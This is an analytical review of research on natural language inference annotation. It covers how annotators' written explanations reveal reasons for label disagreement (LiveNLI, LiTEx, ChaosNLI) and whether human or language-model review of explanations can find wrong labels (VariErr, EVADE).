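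The trial with explanations provides little evidence about whether they improve training data. When Nangia and colleagues trained RoBERTa on one protocol's questions and tested it on another's, the choice of training data made little difference. On the Expert questions, for example, the model scored 80.6% after training on Baseline and 81.2% after training on Justification. They note that 1,500 questions may be too few to show a benefit.

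A harder test set isn't always better, either. Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that adversarial test sets guarantee low scores for current models but obscure the abilities that researchers want to measure. This objection applies less to the Expert questions, because Nangia and colleagues selected writers based on human judgements of their work and did not select questions because they fooled a model.

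### Explanations for reviewers

Explanations could help other people notice bad items even if they don't change what writers produce, but neither Nangia and colleagues nor Parrish and colleagues tested this. In the question-answering trial, reviewers checked each question using the passage and the answer choices. The researchers read 100 of the explanations to judge their quality, but did not use them to reject questions. Parrish and colleagues had no explanations to show their reviewers.

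Some evidence suggests that giving reasons helps people choose labels. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, asked workers to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search topic and to copy two or three supporting sentences from the page. The judgements became more reliable even when the researchers ignored the copied sentences. Experienced workers took 29 seconds per judgement, compared with 27 without the requirement.

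This is consistent with the result for question writers. Choosing a label requires careful reading, which asking for evidence encourages, but writing a hard question also requires invention. Copied evidence is harder to fake than an explanation. Kutlu and colleagues suggest that finding a plausible passage for a random answer takes about as much effort as doing the task honestly, whereas a worker can paste the same vague explanation under any question.

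Kutlu and colleagues also designed a two-stage version of the task, in which a second worker uses the copied sentences to confirm or correct the first worker's judgement. Researchers could adapt this to NLI by giving two groups of reviewers the same pairs, showing only one group the writers' explanations, and counting how many bad labels each group caught. They should also count how many each group accepted, because a persuasive explanation could convince a reviewer that the woman with the headphones must be listening to music.

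## LiveNLI and LiTEx: why people choose different labels

When two careful people choose different labels for the same pair, they may have read the sentences differently, assumed different facts or meant different things by "neutral". Unlike the labels alone, a written explanation often shows which of these happened, but only if each person explains their own label.

### Three labels for one phone call

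In *Explaining Simple Natural Language Inference* (2019), Kalouli, Buis and colleagues had 12 graduate students relabel 224 pairs from SICK, one of the datasets Camburu and colleagues used to test their joint model. Three students judged each pair in each direction and justified every label.

In one pair, the premise is that a man is talking on the phone and the hypothesis is that he is making a phone call. One of the three students chose neutral because the man may not have started the call. Another chose contradiction because someone who is still making a call is not yet talking. The third chose entailment because talking on the phone implies a phone call. The students understood "making a phone call" in three different ways, but from the votes alone they would look careless.

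The students' labels also depended on which sentence was the premise. All 12 agreed that a dog sprinting in the water is running in the water. With the sentences reversed, 75% chose neutral and 25% entailment. One justification was that "sprinting" and "running" mean much the same in everyday situations.

The justifications also exposed a problem with the instructions, which told students to treat the premise as everything they knew about a picture. One student chose contradiction for a premise about two sumo wrestlers fighting and a hypothesis about a man riding a water toy, because the people and activities were completely different. Kalouli and colleagues consider this a mistake, since nothing connects the man to the wrestlers. But a student following the instructions could reasonably conclude that a picture of two wrestlers doesn't also contain a water toy. This confusion wasn't visible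 in the overall agreement, which was 73% with a kappa of 0.64.

Kalouli and colleagues then tagged the pairs for features that the justifications had suggested. Agreement was 60% on pairs with loosely defined words and 77% on the rest. It was also low, at 62%, on pairs in which the two sentences might be about different people or events. Because they chose these features after reading justifications for the same pairs, the differences may be smaller in other data.

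### How LiveNLI differs from e-SNLI

Jiang and colleagues built LiveNLI to study disagreement. They chose 110 MultiNLI pairs on which the original five annotators had disagreed and 12 on which they had agreed. They recruited 48 native English speakers through Surge AI, a data-labelling company, and collected 1,415 explanations, at least ten for each pair. Annotators could choose more than one label if they explained all of them.

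The form discouraged the templates common in e-SNLI. The instructions were to describe the circumstances in which X doesn't mean Y, instead of writing "Just because X doesn't mean Y". For a neutral pair, this means describing a specific situation in which the premise is true but the hypothesis is false.

More importantly, LiveNLI's annotators explained their own labels. The e-SNLI explanations can show several reasons for choosing a label, while LiveNLI's can also show why some people reject it.

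### Two readings of one pair

In one LiveNLI pair, the premise is that most pundits side with the commentator George Stephanopoulos in arguing that only air strikes would be politically acceptable. The hypothesis is that he has a very large pundit following because of this stance. Averaged over the annotators, the labels were 40% entailment, 30% neutral and 30% contradiction.

Some annotators thought the main claim was that he has a large following. One chose entailment because "most pundits" could mean a very large number. Another chose neutral because it could mean only two pundits out of three.

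Other annotators accepted that he had a large following but questioned whether his stance was the reason. One of them chose neutral because pundits might follow him for something else. Another chose contradiction because a single issue wouldn't win anyone a large following overnight.

Annotators sometimes choose different labels partly because they are trying to settle different points, which Jiang and colleagues call "questions under discussion". This contributed to disagreement on 28 of the 122 pairs. Only disagreements over what is likely and over what a word covers were more common.

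Two of these annotators chose neutral for different reasons, which is an example of within-label variation. Jiang and colleagues found 16 cases, in about 13% of the pairs. In another case, a speaker is sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." One annotator chose contradiction because the premise is about winter, not summer. Another chose it because someone who hates dead plants probably loves summer. If the speaker had complained about heating prices instead, the first annotator could have written the same explanation, but the second would have had much less reason to choose contradiction.

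Labels also varied on the 12 pairs whose original labels were unanimous. One premise mentions wax models on display in a museum, and the hypothesis is that thousands of people come to see them. All five original annotators had chosen neutral, but some LiveNLI annotators chose entailment because museums generally attract many visitors. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that the variation is genuine.

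The wording of LiveNLI's form may have contributed to the different labels, though. It asked whether the hypothesis was "most likely to be true", whereas MultiNLI had followed SNLI's stricter standard of definitely true. The LiveNLI annotators could therefore have agreed with the original five that thousands of visitors to the museum were likely but not certain, and still chosen a different label.

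Annotators' explanations also improve on experts' guesses about why people disagree. Two of the researchers had previously sorted the 110 contested pairs by likely source of disagreement, without any explanations. When one of them sorted the pairs again using the explanations, the two classifications agreed poorly (α = 0.30). Part of the mismatch arose because a new category, "question under discussion", replaced two older ones.

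### Eight kinds of reason

Comparing explanations by hand is slow, and different readers may group them differently. *LiTEx* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines eight categories of explanation. The first six rely on the premise and hypothesis, and the last two on world knowledge. The examples below are shortened from e-SNLI.

| Category | What the explanation relies on | Example |
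|---|---|---|
| Coreference | Two phrases refer to the same person or thing | The man in the black shirt is the man in the black t-shirt. |
| Syntactic | The hypothesis rephrases the premise | "The women were walking downtown" rewords a longer sentence about two women on a downtown sidewalk. |
| Semantic | The meanings of words | A red plaid hat is a type of hat. |
| Pragmatic | Something the text implies without stating it | If a girl takes off her shoes, she becomes barefoot. |
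| Absence of mention | Information missing from the premise | Nothing is said about a lake. |
| Logical structure conflict | Numbers, negation or mutually exclusive states | Three is not two. |
| Factual knowledge | A widely known fact | Not all houses have swimming pools. |
| Inferential knowledge | Customs, causes or what usually happens | A girl in a blue dress need not be a flower girl at a wedding. |

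A trained annotator assigned one category to each explanation of 1,002 e-SNLI pairs, after splitting the few explanations that contained several inferences. On 613 pairs, or 61%, the explanations fell into more than one category. The share was 78% for entailment pairs, 57% for contradiction and 48% for neutral. Because e-SNLI's workers all had to justify the same label for each pair, all of this variation is among explanations of the same label.

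The 61% is much higher than LiveNLI's 13% mainly because Jiang and colleagues counted only very different explanations, whereas LiTEx counts any change of category. In one pair, the premise has a person standing outside with a pile of coconuts on the ground, and the hypothesis is that the person is near the coconuts. One worker wrote that being with a pile of coconuts implies being near it, and another wrote that a person who is with the coconuts is near them. The annotator tagged the first explanation as semantic and the second as inferential knowledge, although they give practically the same reason.

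The annotator applied the categories consistently. A second annotator tagged 201 other explanations and agreed with the first 89% of the time (κ = 0.86). Agreement was among the weakest for factual knowledge, which is easy to confuse with similar categories. For instance, "Not all houses have swimming pools" could also count as absence of mention, because the premise describes a house party without mentioning a pool.

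Highlights would miss many of these differences. In one pair, two workers highlighted the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One explained that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other wrote that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. Stacey and colleagues found highlights about as useful as sentences for directing a model's attention, but sentences are better for learning why people chose a label.

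### Whether models produce the same range of reasons

Having a model write the possible reasons would be cheaper. Jiang and colleagues tried this with text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, and judged its explanations for 35 pairs. About 80% supported the label they accompanied, but only about 60% were also plausible. Both of the explanations they print for the pair about Stephanopoulos are only about whether "most pundits" amounts to a large following, not why the pundits follow him.

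Newer models did better when Hong and colleagues gave them the eight categories. To compare model-written explanations with human ones, they plotted each explanation as a point, with similar texts close together, and drew a boundary around the model's points. Without the categories, GPT-4o's boundary enclosed at least one human explanation for 22% of the pairs and all the human explanations for 2%. With the categories, these figures rose to 56% and 11%.

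Any kind of variety raises the score on this measure, because explanations that are further apart enclose more space. The share of GPT-4o's enclosed area that overlapped with the human area didn't increase (5.7% without the categories and 5.6% with them). The categories probably lead the model to mention more of the reasons people gave, but also many that nobody gave.

### Same reason, different label

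In *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the same group applied LiTEx to datasets whose annotators had chosen their own labels. The group tagged 1,404 explanations from LiveNLI and 1,933 from VariErr. For VariErr, the same four people labelled and explained 500 MultiNLI pairs and, according to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), judged the pooled explanations two months later. Two taggers agreed well on a sample of 100 explanations from each dataset, with a kappa of 0.83 for LiveNLI and 0.79 for VariErr.

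One LiveNLI premise describes an author who began with hunches about what can go wrong in agency management, and the hypothesis is that the hunches weren't realistic. One annotator chose neutral because the premise doesn't indicate whether the hunches were plausible. Another chose contradiction and explained, "It was not stated that the hunches were unrealistic." Both noticed the same gap in the premise but disagreed about which label to give a claim that the premise doesn't support.

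Clearer definitions of the labels could settle the disagreement about hunches, although the students' confusion over the sumo wrestlers suggests that clear definitions are hard to write. The disagreement about Stephanopoulos would remain, because no definition of "neutral" would determine which part of that sentence is its main point.

Annotators also differ in the kinds of reasons they tend to give. Hong and colleagues compared four LiveNLI annotators who had all judged the same 115 pairs. One relied on inferential knowledge in 54% of explanations, while the other three did so in 16 to 26%. In VariErr, the share of explanations based on absence of mention ranged from 28 to 44% across annotators.

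Knowing how someone reasons is not enough to predict which labels they will prefer. In LiveNLI, the annotator who relied most on inferential knowledge chose neutral least, for 26% of labels, which could be because outside knowledge fills gaps that the premise leaves. But in VariErr, the annotator who used it most also chose neutral most, for 59%.

To compare labels with reasons, Hong and colleagues grouped the sentence pairs by how four annotators' labels had split. They then calculated category agreement, the share of the six possible pairings of annotators in which both explanations had the same category.

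| Split of the four labels | VariErr: share of pairs | VariErr: category agreement | LiveNLI: share of pairs | LiveNLI: category agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 43.8% | 0.76 | 21.7% | 0.62 |
| Three to one | 29.0% | 0.60 | 34.8% | 0.56 |
| Two to two | 23.4% | 0.56 | 23.5% | 0.60 |
| Two, one and one | 4.0% | 0.50 | 20.0% | 0.54 |

In VariErr, category agreement falls steadily as the labels become more divided. In LiveNLI, it falls less and rises again for pairs whose labels split two to two. The exact percentages imply that the VariErr figures cover 304 pairs, with only 12 in the most divided group, so that group's 0.50 is uncertain. The LiveNLI groups are small too, with 23 to 40 pairs each.

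Some of the decline in VariErr also follows from how the categories are defined. Explanations based on absence of mention usually accompany the neutral label, so annotators who choose different labels will often give explanations from different categories too. The more informative top row shows that even when all four annotators chose the same label, about a quarter of the pairings in VariErr and 38% of those in LiveNLI had explanations from different categories.

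### Whether wording predicts disagreement

If certain words reliably caused disagreement, researchers could find the pairs that annotators label differently without asking for explanations. Words such as "no", "every" and "most" are good candidates because they change which inferences are valid. "Some dogs bark" entails "Some animals bark", but "No dogs bark" doesn't entail "No animals bark".

Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, tested this on the 3,113 SNLI and MultiNLI pairs in ChaosNLI. The amount of disagreement on a pair is its entropy,

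H = −Σ p · log₂ p,

where p is the share of annotators who chose each label. Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and about 1.585 when the three labels are equally common.

Features such as negation and quantifiers accounted for only a few percent of the variation in entropy. On the 498 pairs that also had LiTEx categories, the mix of categories did not differ detectably between hypotheses with and without such words. All of these pairs come from contested parts of SNLI and MultiNLI, so the features might matter more in ordinary data. Kalouli and colleagues found higher agreement on pairs with negation, but their pairs were mostly simple, such as "Nobody is holding a hedgehog" and "Someone is holding a hedgehog".

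Annotators can also disagree about pairs that contain none of these words. One premise is that tourist information offices can be very helpful, and the hypothesis is that some are very unhelpful. Of 100 annotators, 25 chose entailment, 49 neutral and 26 contradiction. Perhaps those who chose entailment took "can be" to mean that some offices aren't helpful, but ChaosNLI has no explanations that would confirm this.

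### When a photo replaces the caption

If people disagree because a short text gives too little information, more evidence should reduce the disagreement. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 225 SNLI pairs originally labeled neutral. Five annotators judged each hypothesis against the caption and later against the photo it describes. Each time, they gave a label, an explanation and a confidence score from 1 to 6.

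The photos didn't reduce disagreement overall. Average entropy was 0.47 with captions and 0.54 with photos, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Disagreement fell on 63 pairs and rose on 85.

One caption reads "A man, a gun, and a dog", and the hypothesis is that a hunter is posing with his dog. From the caption alone, all five annotators chose neutral. With the photo, two chose neutral, two chose contradiction because the man was shooting, not posing, and one chose entailment because he was hunting. The photo settled some questions, but the annotators based their labels on different parts of the hypothesis, as they had in the Stephanopoulos example.

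One researcher compared each annotator's two explanations for each of the 170 pairs on which the pattern of disagreement had changed. A second researcher checked 101 of the comparisons and agreed with 89% of them.

| | Same reason | Different reason |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | 234 | 157 |
| Different label | 14 | 414 |

The remaining 31 of the 850 comparisons were unclear. When annotators kept their label, they changed their reason 40% of the time. One annotator chose contradiction for the caption because a girl was playing instead of learning a new program, and for the photo because her parents weren't in it.

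It is hard to know how much of this change the photos caused. People might also give a new reason if they judged the same caption twice, especially when a sentence has several parts that could be wrong. Riedler and colleagues had no group that did this. They also compared explanations only for pairs where disagreement had changed, so the 40% may not hold for the other pairs.

The 14 cases with the same reason but a different label resemble the example about the hunches. A single annotator used the labels inconsistently for a hypothesis set in Colorado, choosing neutral for the caption because the people could be there, and contradiction for the photo because there was no evidence that they were.

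Annotators were fairly confident even when they disagreed. With captions, their average confidence was 5.4 out of 6 when all five agreed and 4.7 when they split three to two. Asking annotators how sure they are would therefore miss many contested pairs.

### What disputed labels mean for model errors

A model is marked wrong when it chooses a defensible label that differs from the dataset's. This may explain many of the 40 MultiNLI errors by Llama 3.1 405B in which Madaan and colleagues found room for interpretation. They compared examples with the labels in ChaosNLI.

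In one example, the premise is "of course you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. The dataset's label is contradiction, which 69 of the 100 annotators chose. The other 31 chose neutral, which the model also predicted.

In another example, the premise is that someone thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's, and the hypothesis is that the person would like working on Liddy's campaign the best. The model and 66 of the 100 annotators chose entailment, but the dataset's label is neutral.

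Disputed labels can also make a model look better than it is. For the premise "Sorry but that's how it is" and a hypothesis that there are no apologies, the model predicts contradiction, which matches the dataset's label. But 40 annotators chose contradiction, while 48 chose entailment. The right label may depend on whether "sorry" is a real apology or a figure of speech.

The inspection probably overstates how many errors come from disputed labels. Madaan and colleagues were looking for ambiguity, and they don't report reading a similar sample of correct answers for comparison. Also, the examples they print come from ChaosNLI, whose creators had selected contested pairs.

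Their second test is less subjective. They rescored six models on the ChaosNLI pairs, replacing each original label with the most common of the 100 new ones.

| Model | MultiNLI pairs: original → new labels | SNLI pairs: original → new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5 → 51.0% | 55.3 → 55.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.7 → 67.5% | 60.4 → 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.0 → 69.7% | 64.6 → 67.3% |
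| Mistral 7B | 50.0 → 53.2% | 49.5 → 48.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 54.0 → 51.5% | 63.1 → 64.3% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.2 → 67.0% | 64.9 → 67.8% |

On the MultiNLI pairs, the new labels raised the scores of five models, three of them by more than five points. The effect on the SNLI pairs was mixed. Llama 3.1 405B's error rate on MultiNLI fell from 36% to 30%, so better majority labels removed about a sixth of its apparent errors.

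Some of the remaining 30% may be defensible, because a majority among 100 annotators can be narrow. The larger models were most accurate on pairs with low entropy and less accurate on pairs that divided people more. Riedler and colleagues found a similar pattern in 13 smaller models that accept text and images. With only five annotators per pair, some decline is inevitable, since one changed vote reverses a three-to-two majority.

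A model's uncertainty is a poor guide to which pairs people disagree on. In Riedler and colleagues' tests, the correlation between the models' uncertainty and the annotators' was typically about 0.24 for captions and 0.15 for photos.

Researchers could report accuracy separately for pairs that people agree on and pairs that they don't. An error on a unanimous pair is much stronger evidence that a model has failed, although the museum example shows that five matching labels don't guarantee that other people would agree.

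For contested pairs, researchers need annotators' reasons as well as their labels. The 31 people who chose neutral for the pair about Cuba may have thought that an idea can be good even if it is unpopular with those affected. A model's neutral prediction would be defensible if it rested on that reason, but it would be a mistake if the model predicted neutral because it found no mention of annexation in the premise, even though 31 people gave the same label.

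## VariErr and EVADE: using explanations to find wrong labels

As in the example of the woman wearing headphones, vote counts don't show whether a minority label is a mistake or a fair reading, but the annotators' reasons for their labels sometimes do.

One MultiNLI pair has the premise "Students of human misery can savor its underlying sadness and futility" and the hypothesis that these students "will be delighted to see how sad it truly is". Of four annotators, two chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction. The annotator who chose entailment explained that savoring something implies delight. The one who chose contradiction wrongly claimed that "savor" means to understand, not to enjoy. Entailment and contradiction got one vote each, but only entailment has a defensible reason.

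### Asking annotators to review their own reasons

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, built the dataset that contains this pair in order to separate annotation errors from label variation. They drew 500 pairs at random from the MultiNLI part of ChaosNLI, so the original annotators had disagreed about all of them. Their own four annotators were Master's students in computational linguistics and Weber-Genzel. They worked in two rounds:

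1. Each annotator gave every pair one or more labels and wrote one sentence to explain each label. This produced 1,933 explanations. Annotators could also answer "I don't know".
2. At least a month later, the same four people read all the explanations for each pair, including their own, without the writers' names. For each one, they answered whether it made sense for its label: yes, no or "I don't know".

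A label on a pair counts as an error if none of the annotators who gave it answered yes to their own explanation. The other annotators' answers don't affect this.

People wrote VariErr's explanations. Hong and colleagues mistakenly call them "model-generated" in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, but note a few lines later that the labels and explanations came from the same annotators. Riedler and colleagues also describe the explanations as written by annotators.

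For the pair about human misery, the second round went as follows:

| Label | Explanation, in short | Its writer's verdict | Others who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Savoring implies delight | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| Neutral | It isn't clear whether they will be delighted | No | 2 of 3 |
| Neutral | They may be delighted or tormented | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| Contradiction | Savoring means understanding, not enjoying | No | 0 of 3 |

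Contradiction is an error because the only annotator who chose it withdrew it. Entailment remains valid, although two of the other three annotators rejected the explanation for it. The third had chosen neutral but changed their mind and accepted the explanation for entailment. Neutral also remains valid because the other annotator who chose it stood by their explanation.

### How many labels were errors

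VariErr counts each label once per pair, even if several annotators chose it, which gives 878 labels on the 500 pairs. The table shows how many of these were errors. The last column uses a different rule, which counts a label as an error unless at least two of the other three annotators accept one of its explanations.

| Label | Before review | Errors by self-review | Errors if the others decide |
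|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 263 | 53 (20%) | 86 (33%) |
| Neutral | 403 | 23 (6%) | 68 (17%) |
| Contradiction | 212 | 53 (25%) | 82 (39%) |
| All | 878 | 129 (15%) | 236 (27%) |

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report that annotators identified errors in 188 of the 500 pairs. Since only 129 labels meet their definition of an error, the 188 must include pairs on which someone withdrew an explanation but the label still counted as valid.

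Much of the disagreement between annotators was not due to error. The average pair had 1.76 labels before the review and 1.50 after, and agreement (Krippendorff's α) rose only from 0.35 to 0.50. Some of this rise is automatic, because few annotators had chosen most of the removed labels.

Annotators seldom withdrew a neutral label, perhaps because they can nearly always defend it by pointing to something the premise leaves out. When the other annotators' judgments decide which labels count as errors, the number of neutral errors triples.

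Researchers who reuse VariErr don't always remove the errors. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which systems predicted either the distribution of labels for each pair or each annotator's label. The organizers used the labels from before the review, so a system could get credit for predicting a label that the annotator later withdrew.

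### Finding the errors automatically

Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested whether other methods could find the 129 errors. Each method ranked all 878 labels from most to least suspicious, and they scored the ranking by its average precision:

AP = (1/129) · Σ P(k), summed over the positions k at which the 129 errors appear

P(k) is the share of errors among the top k labels. If there were only two errors and a method ranked them first and third, its average precision would be (1 + 2/3)/2, or 83%. A random order scores about 15%, the share of errors in the data.

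One automatic method, Datamaps, trains a small classifier on the labels themselves and records the probability it assigns to each label after every pass through the data. It flags labels with a low average probability as possible errors. The GPT models instead received each pair with all its human explanations and estimated the probability that each explanation made sense for its label.

| Method | Uses explanations | Average precision | Errors in the top 100 |
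|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | No | 14.7% | 15 |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 17.6% | 21 |
| Datamaps | No | 22.8% | 24 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 31.3% | 46 |
| Fewest votes among ChaosNLI's 100 annotators | No | 32.5% | 35 |
| Fewest votes among VariErr's four annotators | No | 40.8% | 42 |
| Fewest "yes" answers from the other annotators | Yes | 46.5% | 47 |

GPT-4 found almost as many errors in its top 100 as the human reviewers did, though it ranked the remaining errors less well. At least 43 of its 54 false alarms were valid labels on pairs with more than one valid label. GPT-4 therefore often mistook a valid minority interpretation for an error, the confusion that VariErr was meant to resolve.

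Weber-Genzel and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have done well because it had the explanations. But GPT-3.5 had them too and scored below Datamaps. They did not run GPT-4 on the labels alone, which would have tested the suggestion.

Counting the four annotators' votes for each label worked surprisingly well, but the definition of an error favors this method. Annotators did not stand by about 11% of their explanations. If they did this independently, a label with one vote would be an error about 11% of the time, and a label with two votes only about 1% of the time. Nearly all errors should therefore be labels with one vote, regardless of how good the explanations are.

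Telling good single-vote labels from bad ones is harder. Weber-Genzel and colleagues nearly tested this when they ranked the labels by votes and used a second method only to break ties. Average precision rose from 40.8% to 50.4% with Datamaps, 49.8% with ChaosNLI's votes, 47.8% with the other annotators' answers and 47.4% with GPT-4. The methods that used explanations were no better at breaking ties than those that didn't.

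VariErr is good evidence that annotators reject some of their own labels when they see them again, but weaker evidence that explanations are needed to find these labels. Annotators might have noticed many of the same errors if they had labelled the pairs again a month later without explanations. A comparison group that did so would show how much the explanations added.

### Models that write and judge the reasons

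The review also takes a lot of time. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, so the second round alone took 28 minutes of work for each error it found. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) replaced the annotators with language models in both rounds, using two sizes each of Llama and Qwen (7 to 72 billion parameters) on the same 500 pairs.

For each pair and each of the three labels, a model listed every distinct explanation for why the label was right. The prompt allowed it to give none if it considered the label wrong. The same model then scored how well each explanation supported the label, from 0 to 1. If none of a label's explanations scored above a threshold τ, the label counted as an error.

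Zuo and colleagues tried three ways of scoring. The model received its own explanations for a pair one at a time, all of them together, or the explanations from all four models together. The table gives results for the last method.

| | Explanations | Labels justified per pair | Labels kept per pair | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 8,845 | 3.00 | 2.35 | 13.9% |
| Llama 70B | 4,022 | 3.00 | 2.33 | 26.8% |
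| Qwen 7B | 4,047 | 2.87 | 1.49 | 14.5% |
| Qwen 72B | 3,920 | 3.00 | 2.15 | 18.8% |
| Annotators | 1,933 | 1.76 | 1.50 | – |

Three of the four models justified all three labels for every pair, while the annotators justified an average of 1.76 labels per pair. When a model writes reasons on request, the existence of a reason is no evidence that the label is right, so the scoring step alone has to separate good labels from bad ones.

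The scoring depends on a threshold, which Zuo and colleagues chose separately for each model and scoring method after testing values from 0.1 to 0.9. They looked for thresholds that kept the spread of labels close to ChaosNLI's 100 votes and also matched the labels that VariErr's annotators had validated. The chosen thresholds range from 0.2 to 0.9. Someone with a new dataset would not have these human labels for setting the threshold, and collecting them would use up some of the savings.

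Zuo and colleagues measured the overlap between the model's labels and human judgement using precision, the share of the model's labels that annotators had validated, and recall, the share of validated labels that the model kept. Without a threshold, precision was about 50%, because annotators had validated 749 of the 1,500 possible labels. Raising the threshold generally improved precision for the larger models but lowered recall, which fell sharply at thresholds above about 0.7.

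Zuo and colleagues emphasize that most human-validated labels also passed the models' check, but this check was not very demanding. Llama 70B kept an average of 2.33 of the three possible labels per pair, so discarding the same number of labels at random would have kept about 78% of the validated ones. It kept about 1,165 labels, and even if these included all 749 that the annotators validated, more than a third would be labels the annotators had withdrawn or never given. Some of these may be fair readings that the four annotators missed. Zuo and colleagues present the wider coverage as an advantage, but they don't report asking anyone to check the extra labels.

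The models were also poor at finding the errors that VariErr's annotators had identified. Of the 12 combinations of model and scoring method, only Llama 70B with all the explanations had a higher average precision than Datamaps. The two small models did about as well as random ordering.

### Training after removing the errors

Cleaner labels should help with training, so Zuo and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on ordinary MultiNLI and then on different versions of the VariErr labels. If a pair had two labels, each counted for half. They tested the models on 550 other ChaosNLI pairs using F1, which accounts for both missed labels and wrongly predicted ones, and KL divergence, which is lower when the predicted spread of labels is closer to that of the 100 annotators.

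| Labels used for training | BERT: F1 | RoBERTa: F1 | BERT: KL | RoBERTa: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All human labels | 58.4% | 62.5% | 0.170 | 0.167 |
| Without the errors annotators found | 55.0% | 61.3% | 0.251 | 0.247 |
| Without the errors models found (average of 12 versions) | 60.6% | 65.1% | 0.190 | 0.193 |
| All three labels for every pair | 45.0% | 33.1% | 0.118 | 0.119 |

Removing the errors that annotators had found lowered F1 by 3.4 points for BERT and 1.2 for RoBERTa, while removing the errors that models had found raised it by 0.2 to 5.7 points in every version. Zuo and colleagues conclude that removing the errors found by models is better for fine-tuning than removing those found by annotators.

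The KL results support only part of this. On average, models trained without the model-detected errors did better than those trained without the human-detected errors, but in 23 of 24 cases they did worse than models trained on all the human labels.

KL divergence is also a doubtful measure of label quality here. The last row of the table comes from the models' explanations before any scoring, when every pair had all three labels in equal shares. These labels contain no information about the pairs, yet training on them gave a lower KL divergence than training on any version of the human labels. People disagree about the test pairs, so a model that spreads its predictions widely does well. Removing any label, right or wrong, makes the training data look more certain and can raise the KL divergence. The rise after the annotators' review therefore doesn't show that they removed good labels.

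The F1 results are more convincing but still uncertain. Zuo and colleagues do not report how much scores vary between training runs, and with only 550 test pairs, a difference of two points could easily be due to chance. All the gains are measured against the same baseline, so a single baseline run that scored low by chance would make every version look better.

The comparison also favored the models over the annotators. Zuo and colleagues chose the thresholds partly to match ChaosNLI's votes on the training pairs, then tested the trained models against ChaosNLI's votes on other pairs. VariErr's annotators judged only whether their reasons made sense. A fairer test would set the thresholds without ChaosNLI and include a control that removes the same number of single-vote labels at random. If random removal raised F1 as much, error detection would not be the cause of the increase.

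### Whether self-review finds mistakes

VariErr treats a label as wrong when its annotators no longer stand by it. This criterion can misjudge labels, because people can repeat a mistake or abandon a good answer. In one pair, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction because the text gives 5 or 6 cents, not $5, and later withdrew the label. Two of the other three annotators accepted it. Weber-Genzel and colleagues print a sample of GPT output in which this explanation has a score of 0.9.

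The self-review seems right here, since a price that can be as low as 5 cents may also be much higher. But if the annotator had agreed with those two colleagues, contradiction would have counted as a valid label.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement*, a statistical study of VariErr from April 2026, provides a broader test of whether annotators reject their own explanations mainly because the text is difficult. It estimates that the chance of rejection varied greatly between annotators (a standard deviation of 1.19 on the log-odds scale) but hardly at all between pairs (0.05). This is evidence against difficult text as the main cause, which should make rejections cluster on particular pairs. On these estimates, a typical annotator rejects about 7% of their own explanations, compared with 21% for an annotator one standard deviation above average and 2% for an annotator one below.

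The annotators with many rejections may have written worse explanations or been stricter reviewers. Another analysis in the same study suggests they were stricter. When all four annotators judged everybody's explanations, the chance of acceptance depended heavily on who was judging (a standard deviation of 1.08) and very little on who had written the explanation (0.13). A label in VariErr may therefore count as an error partly because a strict reviewer wrote it, while a lenient annotator could have made the same mistake and kept the label.

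The study also finds that annotators were less likely to reject their own explanations on ambiguous pairs, with odds about a third lower than on other pairs. It suggests that people regard their own choices there as coherent even when others disagree. This would fit the idea that self-review preserves fair minority readings, but part of the association follows from how the study defines ambiguity. A pair counts as ambiguous if annotators accepted explanations for more than one label, so each time someone withdraws a label, the pair becomes less likely to qualify.

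Removing the writers' names probably didn't make the review fully blind either. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to identify which of VariErr's four annotators had written an explanation. Given a single label and explanation, it was right 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Given groups of 50, it was right 96% of the time. Annotators who recognized their own explanations may have been reluctant to reject them, in which case the 129 errors are an undercount.

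### A small dataset and scores that shift

All these findings come from four people and 500 pairs. With so few annotators, the estimated differences in strictness are imprecise, and one unusually strict person could account for a large share of the errors. The 15% error rate applies only to contested pairs and is probably too high for MultiNLI as a whole. Comparisons between detection methods are also uncertain. A count of 46 errors in the top 100 has a standard error of about five, so GPT-4 and the human reviewers were effectively tied on that measure.

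Another weakness of the EVADE scores is that they depend on which other explanations the model receives. The table gives each model's average score.

| Model | One explanation at a time | With its own other explanations | With all models' explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Llama 70B | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

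The explanations under review are the same in every column, but the chosen threshold for Llama 8B falls from 0.8 to 0.2 when other explanations are present, so a score of 0.6 doesn't have a fixed meaning. Zuo and colleagues suggest that models are overconfident when they have nothing to compare an explanation with, and that long lists of explanations may overwhelm smaller models.

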